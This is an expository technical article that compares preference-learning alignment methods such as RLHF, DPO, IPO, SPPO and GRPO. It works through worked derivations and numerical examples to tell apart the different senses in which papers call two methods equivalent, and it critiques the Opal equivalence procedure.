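# Telling Conceptual Advances from Re-derivations in Preference-Learning Alignment Research

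## Preference learning and the ways two methods can be the same

Preference learning trains a language model on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more useful and less harmful. The established technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two main steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to the judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dropped the reward model and trained on the judgements in one supervised step, a method now known as DPO. Many variants followed, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the resulting landscape "bewildering" for people who have to choose a method.

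Some papers in this literature claim that one method "is secretly" another. The DPO paper set the pattern with its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Several later titles concern Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and pushes the model towards those that scored above the group's average. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is secretly DPO. Sullivan and Koller (2025) argue in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that it is secretly a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. Yao and colleagues argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that a close relative of GRPO can learn from data generated by another policy.

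A researcher with a working GRPO system who reads one of these titles has to decide whether the result matters. It might mean that a method that needs less compute would do the same job, or that known facts about DPO also apply to GRPO, or it might be a piece of algebra with no further consequences. The titles don't settle this, and compatible results can appear to conflict because papers use "the same" for different relations. Wu and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO "optimize the same underlying objective". Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proves that GRPO is "fundamentally different from DPO", and cites the paper by Wu and colleagues as consistent with his own proof.

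### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF usually has three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then have this model produce pairs of answers to each prompt, ask people to mark the better one, and fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high reward.

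Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal rewards give 50%, and if the reward for $y_1$ is higher by one point, the chance is about 73%, or about 88% if it is higher by two. Developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression. The assumption is strong. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and annotators disagree with one another, as Raheja and Pochhi point out.

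Only differences in reward enter the formula. If every answer to a prompt gains five points, the model predicts the same choices, so the data cannot determine the overall level of reward. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same best policy, and DPO depends on the freedom to choose among them.

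The policy is the language model in training, seen as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers. The last phase seeks the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model from the first phase. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without this penalty, the policy could drift to strange texts on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Since text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they usually optimize it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning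 algorithm. PPO requires keeping several large models in memory and sampling fresh answers throughout training.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The objective has an exact solution on paper. For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, it is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

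$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The number $Z$, known as the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

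$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Take a prompt with three possible answers, reference probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), rewards (1, 2, 0) and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $r$ | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ |
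|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 3.776$, and the objective at $\pi^*$ equals the logarithm of $Z$, about 1.329. The reference policy scores 1.1, which is its average reward with no penalty. Always giving answer B scores about 0.80, the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.204.

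The last column shows the rewards someone would recover from the two policies without seeing the true rewards. Every entry is the true reward minus 1.329, so this recovers the differences between rewards but not their absolute values. B still scores exactly one point higher than A, and the Bradley-Terry model still predicts that people choose B over A about 73% of the time.

For a real prompt $Z$ is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. The formula for $\pi^*$ is therefore hard to use directly, and Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work. Their own step was to insert the recovered reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z$, and the subtraction removes it. The probability of each recorded choice now depends on the policy alone, and developers can fit the policy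 to the choices as they would have fitted the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $u_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin, and the function that turns a margin into a loss, here $-\log\sigma$, is the link function. Rewriting the reward in terms of the policy is a reparameterization. It turns training into a classification task with no sampling and, under suitable conditions on the data and the model class, leaves the solution of the RLHF problem unchanged.

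A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, weighting each comparison by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight is close to one when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to zero when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

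### Five senses of "the same"

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can use either division or repeated subtraction. Reasonable people disagree on whether these two versions are one algorithm. On a simple machine that stores numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions no longer differ. Blass et al. also argue that whether two algorithms count as the same can depend on what someone wants them for.

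Preference learning has at least five relations that authors call sameness. From strongest to weakest:

1. Same loss: the two training losses take equal values for every policy and every set of data, perhaps up to a constant factor.
2. Same expected gradient: the updates agree on average over the samples that the methods draw, though single updates may differ.
3. Same optimum under ideal conditions: both methods end at the same policy if optimization is exact and the model classes contain the functions they need to.
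4. Same ranking: after training, both methods put the answers to a prompt in the same order.
5. Same measured performance: the trained models score about equally on some test.

If two methods have equal losses, they have equal gradients and therefore the same optimum, which gives the same ranking. None of these implications holds in reverse, so two methods can produce the same ranking but have different optima. Measured performance is only loosely related to these properties because it also depends on the data, the optimizer, the length of training and chance.

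Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO's loss exactly equals the loss of a method that uses a simple process reward model. This holds for any group of answers, provided that the loss averages over tokens and the policy takes one update per batch. GRPO gives each answer one score, its reward relative to the group, and applies that score to every token. Suppose three of the answers sampled for a prompt begin with the same words. This opening has the same probability in all three answers, so only the total of their scores affects its part of the loss. Replacing each score with the average of the three leaves that total unchanged. The process reward model makes this replacement, because it gives an opening the average reward of the answers that continue from it. The theorem still holds when no answers share an opening, but the process reward model is then trivial.

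Two methods are the same in a weaker sense when their gradients agree only on average. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compare supervised fine-tuning with a variant of SPIN, a method that trains a model to favour human demonstrations over its own samples. With a linear link function, SPIN's gradient equals the supervised one plus a term from the model's samples that averages to zero. Suppose the policy in the three-answer example has one adjustable score per answer and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A sample of A contributes a gradient of (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) for the three scores, a sample of B contributes (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), and a sample of C contributes (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8). Weighted by the answers' probabilities, these gradients sum to zero. Each sample still moves the policy, so SPIN's sampling takes extra compute and only adds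 noise.

RLHF and DPO share an optimum under ideal conditions, and Swamy and colleagues give one precise statement of this. Methods that share an optimum can still approach it differently during training. Suppose people prefer B to A in 73.1% of a very large number of comparisons. The logistic loss that DPO uses and the squared loss $(\text{margin} - 1)^2$ are then both lowest at a margin of 1. At a margin of 0, the slope is −0.23 for the logistic loss and −2 for the squared loss. At a margin of 5, the slopes are 0.26 and 8. The squared loss is therefore about nine times as steep at the first margin and thirty times as steep at the second, so no single change of learning rate makes the two agree. Training normally stops before it reaches the optimum, so the two losses can produce different policies.

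Changing $\beta$ is enough to make two methods rank answers identically but have different optimal policies. In the three-answer example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 changes the optimal policy to about (0.182, 0.808, 0.010). The order is still B, A, C, but the model now gives answer B 81% of the time, up from 59%. This matters for reading Gaikwad, whose abstract refers to "algebraically equivalent" objectives. He defines equivalence as identical preference orderings and identical optimal decisions, though a hurried reader will take the phrase to mean equal losses. He also warns that equivalent methods can have different gradients and reach different parameter values.

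Two methods can perform similarly even when their updates differ. Wu and colleagues compared GRPO using groups of two answers with GRPO using groups of sixteen. The smaller groups kept 98.1% of the performance with 12.5% of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. But the two versions weight prompts differently. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, large groups divide the average update by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, while pairs don't. This division doubles the update on a prompt the model solves half the time and more than triples it on one it solves a tenth of the time.

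Methods that share an ideal optimum can also perform differently, and either one may do better. DPO beat PPO in the original experiments. Its summaries won about 61% of comparisons against human-written ones, while PPO's won 57% at best. Swamy and colleagues review later comparisons from academia, industry and open-source projects and find that online training, which also uses answers sampled from the current policy, robustly outperforms purely offline training on a fixed dataset.

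Some claims of sameness do not establish any of the five kinds. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a theorem that GRPO and DPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting". Both gradients are sums of terms that raise a good answer and lower a bad one, but the positive weights on those terms differ. Wu and colleagues argue similarly, counting a loss as contrastive if its gradient raises preferred answers and lowers the others, whatever the coefficients. Two methods can be equivalent in this sense even when only one of them has an optimum. For example, when 73.1% of comparisons favour B over A, DPO's weights balance the pushes towards A and B at a margin of 1, where training stops. If every comparison has a weight of one, the push towards B is always larger, and the policy moves away from A without end.

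This also removes the apparent conflict over GRPO. Gaikwad's proof uses four answers with rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so the gap between the best two answers is 2.0 when they are the whole group and about 0.9 when all four are present. In DPO, the margin between two answers doesn't depend on what else was in the batch. GRPO and DPO share the general shape of their gradients but differ in the weights, so each paper is right about the part it addresses. The summary posted with *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses "same" more loosely, calling those three methods "secretly the same trick". The number is the spread of rewards within a group. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero. These operations are different, so a developer still has to choose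 among them.

### Re-derivation, reformulation and conceptual advance

The sense in which two methods agree does not determine whether the finding is new or useful. A re-derivation is a result whose mathematical content was already available. If its authors did not know this, it is an independent rediscovery. Many re-derivations are deliberate and openly labelled. For example, *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, works through the DPO loss line by line so that students can follow it. A reformulation states a known problem in different variables without changing the problem itself. It may be old or new, since a problem can be familiar for decades before anyone writes it in a particular way.

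A conceptual advance is a result that lets others predict, explain or do something they could not before. The other terms describe where the mathematics came from, so one paper can easily earn both kinds of label. DPO earned both because its formula for the optimum was known and its central move is a change of variables, yet it turned a reinforcement learning problem into a loss that takes a few lines of code. Lambert thinks its largest effect was to make this stage of training easier to experiment with. He also notes that an earlier method of the same type, SLiC-HF, did not catch on, for reasons that are hard to untangle. Adoption is therefore poor evidence of who had an idea first.

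The strength of an equivalence between two methods is a poor guide to how much the result adds. Even an exact equality of losses, which changes nothing about the method, can reveal a flaw in it. Once Sullivan and Koller saw GRPO as scoring intermediate steps, they noticed that it weights each step by how many of the sampled answers pass through it. This weighting can make a model less likely to repeat a successful answer. They added a correcting factor and report higher accuracy and roughly twice the training speed.

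The much looser link between GRPO and DPO also suggested a new prediction, that groups of two should work, even though they were commonly thought too small to estimate an average. But the comparison with DPO may not have been needed to make this prediction. Wu and colleagues prove that with groups of two, the average update weights an answer by its reward minus the model's success rate on the prompt. This is the ordinary advantage found in reinforcement learning textbooks, so a reader who had never heard of DPO could have used it to make the same prediction.

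## Proofs that differently named methods share an objective

Some equivalence proofs cover a whole family of methods by showing that many published methods are special cases of one general objective or loss. Methods in the same family can still train different policies, because the general formula leaves part unspecified and the methods differ in that part.

### Families that contain many losses

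Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from preferences instead of rewards. Let $p^*(y \succ y')$ be the true chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the answers in the data. Their objective, ΨPO, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p^*(y \succ y'))\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

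Here $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function and $\tau$ does the work of $\beta$. The first term gives each answer a fixed score, so the objective has the same form as RLHF's and the same kind of solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{g(y)/\tau}, \qquad g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p^*(y \succ y'))\big].$$

Setting $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log odds, recovers DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ gives $r(y)$ minus a constant, which cancels when the policy is normalized. The optimal policy is therefore the same as for RLHF and DPO.

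IPO comes from the simplest choice, $\Psi(q) = q$. The score $g(y)$ is then the win rate of $y$ against answers from $\mu$, and no Bradley-Terry assumption is necessary. For any two answers, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} = \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\tau}.$$

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the squared gap between the two sides as a loss and prove that $\pi^*$ is its only minimum. A dataset records individual choices, not win rates, so they replace the right side with $1/\tau$ if the annotator chose $y$ and 0 otherwise, and prove that this changes the loss only by a constant. Each pair counts in both orders, and adding the two squares leaves a single square with target $1/(2\tau)$, the form that appears in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023).

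DPO and IPO belong to one family but have different optima. In the earlier three-answer example, with rewards (1, 2, 0), DPO's optimal policy was (0.360, 0.587, 0.053). If the comparisons come from the reference policy and $\tau = 1$, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.477, 0.692 and 0.270, and IPO's optimal policy is (0.483, 0.359, 0.157). The most likely answer is therefore B under DPO but A under IPO. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, IPO's policy can move only a limited distance from the reference.

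IPO was designed to have this limit. If people always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the log odds are infinite and DPO's optimal policy never produces $y'$, however large $\tau$ is. A small dataset can show a unanimous preference by chance. When people prefer $y$ 80% of the time, three comparisons all favour it with probability 51%. IPO's target stays finite even when the preference is unanimous. With $\tau = 1$ and equal reference probabilities, IPO then gives $y$ a probability of 62% and $y'$ 38%. The general objective was therefore useful because it exposed a weakness in DPO and suggested a repair.

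*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of losses, GPO, with the form $\mathbb{E}[f(m)]$. Each loss keeps DPO's margin $m$, the difference between two implicit rewards, but can use any suitable link function $f$.

| Method | $f(m)$ | Behaviour as the margin grows |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | falls forever |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | falls until 1, then rises |
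| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | falls until 1, then stays flat |
| No earlier method | $e^{-m}$ | falls forever |

Picking the better of two answers is binary classification, for which statisticians have developed loss functions over decades. Tang and colleagues could therefore derive new methods from these functions, such as one that uses the exponential loss from the AdaBoost algorithm. IPO's loss matches the earlier formula if $\beta = 2\tau$.

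Their equivalence theorem shows that fitting a reward model with link function $f$ and then finding the best policy under a KL penalty leads to the same optimum as fitting the policy directly with the same $f$. But the theorem does not make different link functions equivalent, because they recover different rewards. The logistic link recovers the Bradley-Terry reward up to a constant, while the squared link recovers the win rate up to shift and scale. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the choice of link function matters for theory too. For general preferences, IPO's optimum has an explicit formula, but DPO's usually has only an implicit condition, and some results proved for IPO hold for DPO only in weaker form.

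In the GPO paper, Tang and colleagues argue that the shape of $f$ at large margins determines how strongly a loss keeps the policy close to its reference. They predicted that the best $\beta$ would differ between choices of $f$, and their experiments supported this.

Later authors sometimes merge the two families. Raheja and Pochhi give the name ΨPO to GPO's formula, which is a convex function of the margin. In the original ΨPO, $\Psi$ acts on a preference probability and need not be convex. Raheja and Pochhi also count GRPO as a special case of ΨPO, although the policy-gradient loss they list for it is not a function of any such margin.

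Sun and colleagues proposed a third family in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (RPO, 2025). Gaikwad credits it with unifying DPO, IPO, SimPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out, a reinforcement learning method. In RPO, one chooses a target for the margin and a measure of distance from that target. A squared distance and a target of 1 give IPO. For DPO, the logistic function converts the margin and the target into choice probabilities, and the distance is the KL divergence between them. As the target goes to infinity, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m)$. The infinite target reveals an assumption in DPO's loss, that every recorded choice is evidence of an unlimited difference. If the target comes from a reward model instead, the policy learns how much better one answer is as well as which one people prefer.

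### Linear SPIN and supervised fine-tuning

Some proofs compare updates instead of optima. The result of Swamy and colleagues on SPIN, the method that favours human demonstrations over the model's own samples, has a proof of a few lines. With a linear link, the loss for one prompt is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

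where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The reference policy has no trainable parameters, so the first term has the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. For the second, the training program draws samples, holds them fixed and differentiates the logarithm. On average this gives

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

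The proof requires no assumptions about what the policy can represent. Swamy and colleagues explain it by analogy with reinforcement learning where every answer earns a reward of 1, so the reward provides no signal for changing the policy.

The theorem, introduced as a "loss equivalence", establishes that the two losses have the same expected gradient when it is computed the usual way, without differentiating through the sampling step. The losses themselves have different values, because the second term equals the KL divergence between the policy and its reference, which is positive once the policy has moved. Differentiating through the sampling step as well would give the gradient of a KL penalty, and the equivalence would fail.

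The theorem also requires samples from the current policy. Suppose the samples come from an old policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and training has since moved the policy to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). If the policy has one adjustable score per answer, the average of the second term's gradient is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) rather than zero, so the samples affect training. The theorem also depends on the linear link. Swamy and colleagues describe SPIN as online DPO with demonstrations as the preferred answers. DPO's logistic link gives each comparison its own weight, so the terms no longer cancel. The theorem therefore does not show that SPIN as published is supervised fine-tuning.

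### How Opal compares two losses

Gaikwad tried to replace individual proofs with a procedure. His algorithm, Opal, takes a preference loss and returns either a standard form, which other losses may share, or a counterexample showing that no such form exists. It starts from a score for each answer and the margin between two scores, and describes each method as a sequence of three operations:

- Add changes the margin by $\phi(y) - \phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is some function of a single answer. DPO uses it to bring in the reference policy.
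- Reweight multiplies the margin by a weight.
- Link applies a function to the margin. Gaikwad includes the loss itself here, and names the logistic, hinge and squared losses as examples.

A method is "reducible" if it meets three conditions. Every Add term must be a difference between single-answer scores (R1). Every weight must depend only on the prompt, so all pairs for that prompt have the same weight (R2). Every Link must be strictly monotone, meaning it always rises or always falls (R3).

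Opal then merges the operations of each type and puts them in a fixed order. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the margins, so Opal also shifts the scores to sum to zero. For example, scores of (3, 2, 1) become (1, 0, −1). The result is the canonical form $\mathrm{Add}[\Phi] \circ \mathrm{Reweight}[s(x)] \circ \mathrm{Link}[g]$, where $\Phi$ is the centred scores. Opal turns this form into a short code, or hash, so that a program can look for matches.

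If a condition fails, Opal returns a witness that a reader can check by hand. Suppose a method puts A ahead of B by 2 and B ahead of C by 3, but A ahead of C by only 4. The differences around the cycle sum to 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, but they would sum to zero if A, B and C had fixed scores. Other witnesses show two pairs with different weights for the same prompt, or one pair whose weight changes when the rest of its group changes.

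Gaikwad applied Opal to 33 methods and reports that 25 of them reduce to 14 canonical forms. DPO shares the most common form with nine other methods, including SPPO, Nash-MD and DNO, which were derived from game theory. SimPO and ORPO share a second form, and IPO and IPO-MD share a third. Gaikwad lists the other eight methods as irreducible. Three of these (PPO, ReMax and RTO) don't have a single margin between complete answers, and he says they are outside Opal's scope. So only five methods failed Opal's tests: GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO and BCO.

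### Checking the verdicts

The paper contains three rules for when two methods are equivalent. Gaikwad first defines equivalence as identical preference orderings and optimal decisions. He later says that two reducible methods are equivalent "if and only if" they have the same centred scores. The third rule, matching hashes, is stricter than the second because the hash also includes the weight and the link function.

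These rules conflict. Scores of (1, 0, −1) and (2, 0, −2) rank three answers identically, and both sets sum to zero, but they are different centred scores. Gaikwad infers equal scores from margins with the same signs, while the uniqueness argument he cites requires equal margins. The example also undermines the claim that the canonical form is unique. Scores of (1, 0, −1) with a weight of 2 produce the same margins as (2, 0, −2) with a weight of 1, and centring does not fix the scale. Even with a fixed scale, the "if and only if" would be false, since (1, 0.5, −1.5) gives the same order and is not a multiple of either.

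Gaikwad also states that objectives with the same canonical scores and monotone links have gradients of the same sign. This can fail when two comparisons push a parameter in opposite directions. Suppose raising a parameter by one unit raises one pair's margin by 1 and lowers another's by 2, and the margins are currently 0 and 3. Under the logistic loss, the first pair pushes the parameter up with a force of 0.5 and the second pushes it down with a force of about 0.09, so training raises it. Under the linear loss $-m$, the forces are 1 and 2, so training lowers it.

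Whether IPO and DPO count as equivalent depends on the rule. They use the same implicit reward, so they are equivalent under the rule about centred scores, but their hashes differ because of the link function. If equal scores were enough for equivalence, IPO and IPO-MD would join DPO's class and bring it to twelve members. IPO also fails R3 because its squared loss falls until the margin reaches 1 and then rises. SLiC fails R3 too because its hinge loss is flat beyond 1. Gaikwad marks both IPO and SLiC as reducible.

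He treats SPPO differently. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for preferences that no single score can represent. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ produces several answers to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. Training moves each answer's log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ towards $\eta(p - 1/2)$, where $p$ is the answer's estimated win rate and $\eta$ is a step size, so an answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. The loss is a squared error on each answer separately, and Wu, Sun and colleagues say that it "does not rely on pairwise comparisons".

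For comparison with DPO, they also give a version for a single pair. With $a$ and $b$ as the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

$$\left(a - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b + \tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12\,(a - b - 1)^2 + \tfrac12\,(a + b)^2.$$

Expanding the squares gives the right-hand side, which is half of IPO's loss plus a penalty on the sum of the two implicit rewards. DPO has no such penalty. At $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, the margin is 1, DPO's loss is 0.313, and SPPO's loss is zero. At $a = -1$ and $b = -2$, the margin and DPO's loss are unchanged, but SPPO's loss is 4.5.

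SPPO's loss is therefore not a function of the margin, so Opal's first step, which is to write it as one, is impossible. In the worked example, Gaikwad finds that the two methods have equal margins but does not compare their losses. The verdict also leaves out the property that Wu, Sun and colleagues considered important. A loss that depends only on the margin can widen the gap between two answers while both become less likely, and SPPO's extra penalty discourages this.

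SPPO is closely related to IPO. With exact normalization, the best policy for one round of SPPO is proportional to $\pi_t(y)\exp(\eta\, w(y))$, where $w(y)$ is the win rate of $y$. In the ΨPO framework, IPO has the same optimal policy when the data and the reference both come from $\pi_t$ and $\tau = 1/\eta$. The two methods therefore share an optimum under ideal conditions, though their losses on individual pairs differ.

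According to Wu, Sun and colleagues, DNO's derived loss compares true and predicted gaps in win rate, but its practical version uses DPO's loss on new data in each round. Opal's classification of DNO fits the practical version but not the derived one. It also leaves out the data, because Opal takes only the formula as input.

SimPO and ORPO differ in the scores themselves. Both start from a length-normalized probability, roughly the average probability per token, but SimPO compares its logarithm and ORPO its log odds. Suppose one pair of answers has normalized probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another has 0.2 and 0.1. The margins for the two pairs are 0.59 and 0.69 in logs but 2.20 and 0.81 in log odds, so SimPO separates the second pair more and ORPO the first. No shift or change of scale converts one set of margins into the other. Raheja and Pochhi also show that ORPO adds a supervised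 fine-tuning loss, while SimPO subtracts a fixed target from the margin.

The table sets three of Opal's verdicts beside the possible rules, comparing scores under a fixed policy and reference.

| Methods | Opal's verdict | Same order of answers | Same centred scores | Same loss on those scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | different | yes | yes | no |
| DPO and SPPO | same | yes | yes | no |
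| SimPO and ORPO | same | yes | no | no |

No column matches all three verdicts, so the count of 14 forms does not measure how many distinct objectives the literature contains. The operations and the cycle test are still useful for describing a loss. But someone who wants to know whether two methods are interchangeable should write out both published losses in full and decide what counts as the same before comparing them.

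### GRPO and DPO

Gaikwad bases his claim that GRPO differs from DPO on his four-answer example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The standard deviation of the full group is 0.438, so the advantages (normalized rewards) of the best two answers differ by 0.91. If those two answers were the whole group, their advantages would differ by 2. Gaikwad prints 0.45 and 0.89 instead of 0.438 and 0.91, but these errors do not affect his argument.

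A more serious problem is that the witness compares two different kinds of quantity. DPO's margin is a difference between scores that the policy assigns, so it changes during training. GRPO's gap is a difference between gradient weights computed from the rewards. DPO's gradient weights also vary between pairs. With $\beta = 1$, a pair has a weight of 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. If R2 applied to gradient weights, DPO would fail it too. Gaikwad excludes PPO from Opal's scope because PPO weights each answer by an advantage and has no explicit pairs, which is also true of GRPO.

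The witness also concerns a single group, whereas an objective depends on the average over all the groups that the policy might produce. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), for example, subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other answers in the group. The gap between the best two answers in the example is 0.80 in the group of two and 0.53 in the group of four, so RLOO fails Gaikwad's test in the same way. But the subtracted average is independent of the answer whose reward it adjusts, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient, by the same cancellation as in the SPIN proof. RLOO therefore follows the gradient of expected reward at every group size, and the witness detects a property of its gradient estimator, not of its objective.

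GRPO needs a separate calculation because it also divides by the spread. Suppose the policy gives the four answers equal probability. In groups of two, the better answer gets 1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. Averaged over possible partners, the four advantages are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. In very large groups they are 1.31, 0.40, −0.29 and −1.43. The gaps between neighbouring answers are equal in the small groups and proportional to the reward differences in the large ones. No rescaling turns one pattern into the other, so with graded rewards the group size changes GRPO's expected gradient, and DPO could match at most one of these versions. Gaikwad's conclusion therefore holds for the expected gradient, but proving it requires this averaging step, which is missing from the witness.

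Wu, Ma and colleagues restrict their proof to answers that are either right or wrong, and this changes the result. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the group is correct, the average GRPO update is

$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for correct and incorrect answers. This leaves out clipping, which limits the size of updates, and division by answer length. Clipping has no effect when the policy takes one update per batch, as Sullivan and Koller note. With 4 correct answers out of 16, the factor is 0.433. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* derives the same expression from counts of correct and incorrect answers.

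For a group of two answers with one correct, GRPO's update is $\frac{1}{2}(s^{+} - s^{-})$. DPO's update on the same pair is $\beta\sigma(-m)(s^{+} - s^{-})$, where $m$ is the margin. When the policy still equals its reference, the margin is zero and DPO's factor is $\beta/2$, so with $\beta = 1$ the first update is the same for both methods. The updates differ more as the margin grows, because DPO's factor shrinks towards zero while GRPO's stays at one half.

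Averaging GRPO's updates again shows what it optimizes in this setting. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. With groups of two, the expected update is the gradient of $p$. With very large groups, it is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Both functions rise with $p$, so for a single prompt their gradients point in the same direction and both are highest at a success rate of 100%. They differ only in the weighting of prompts described earlier, which Wu, Ma and colleagues regard as a design choice, leaving open whether it helps.

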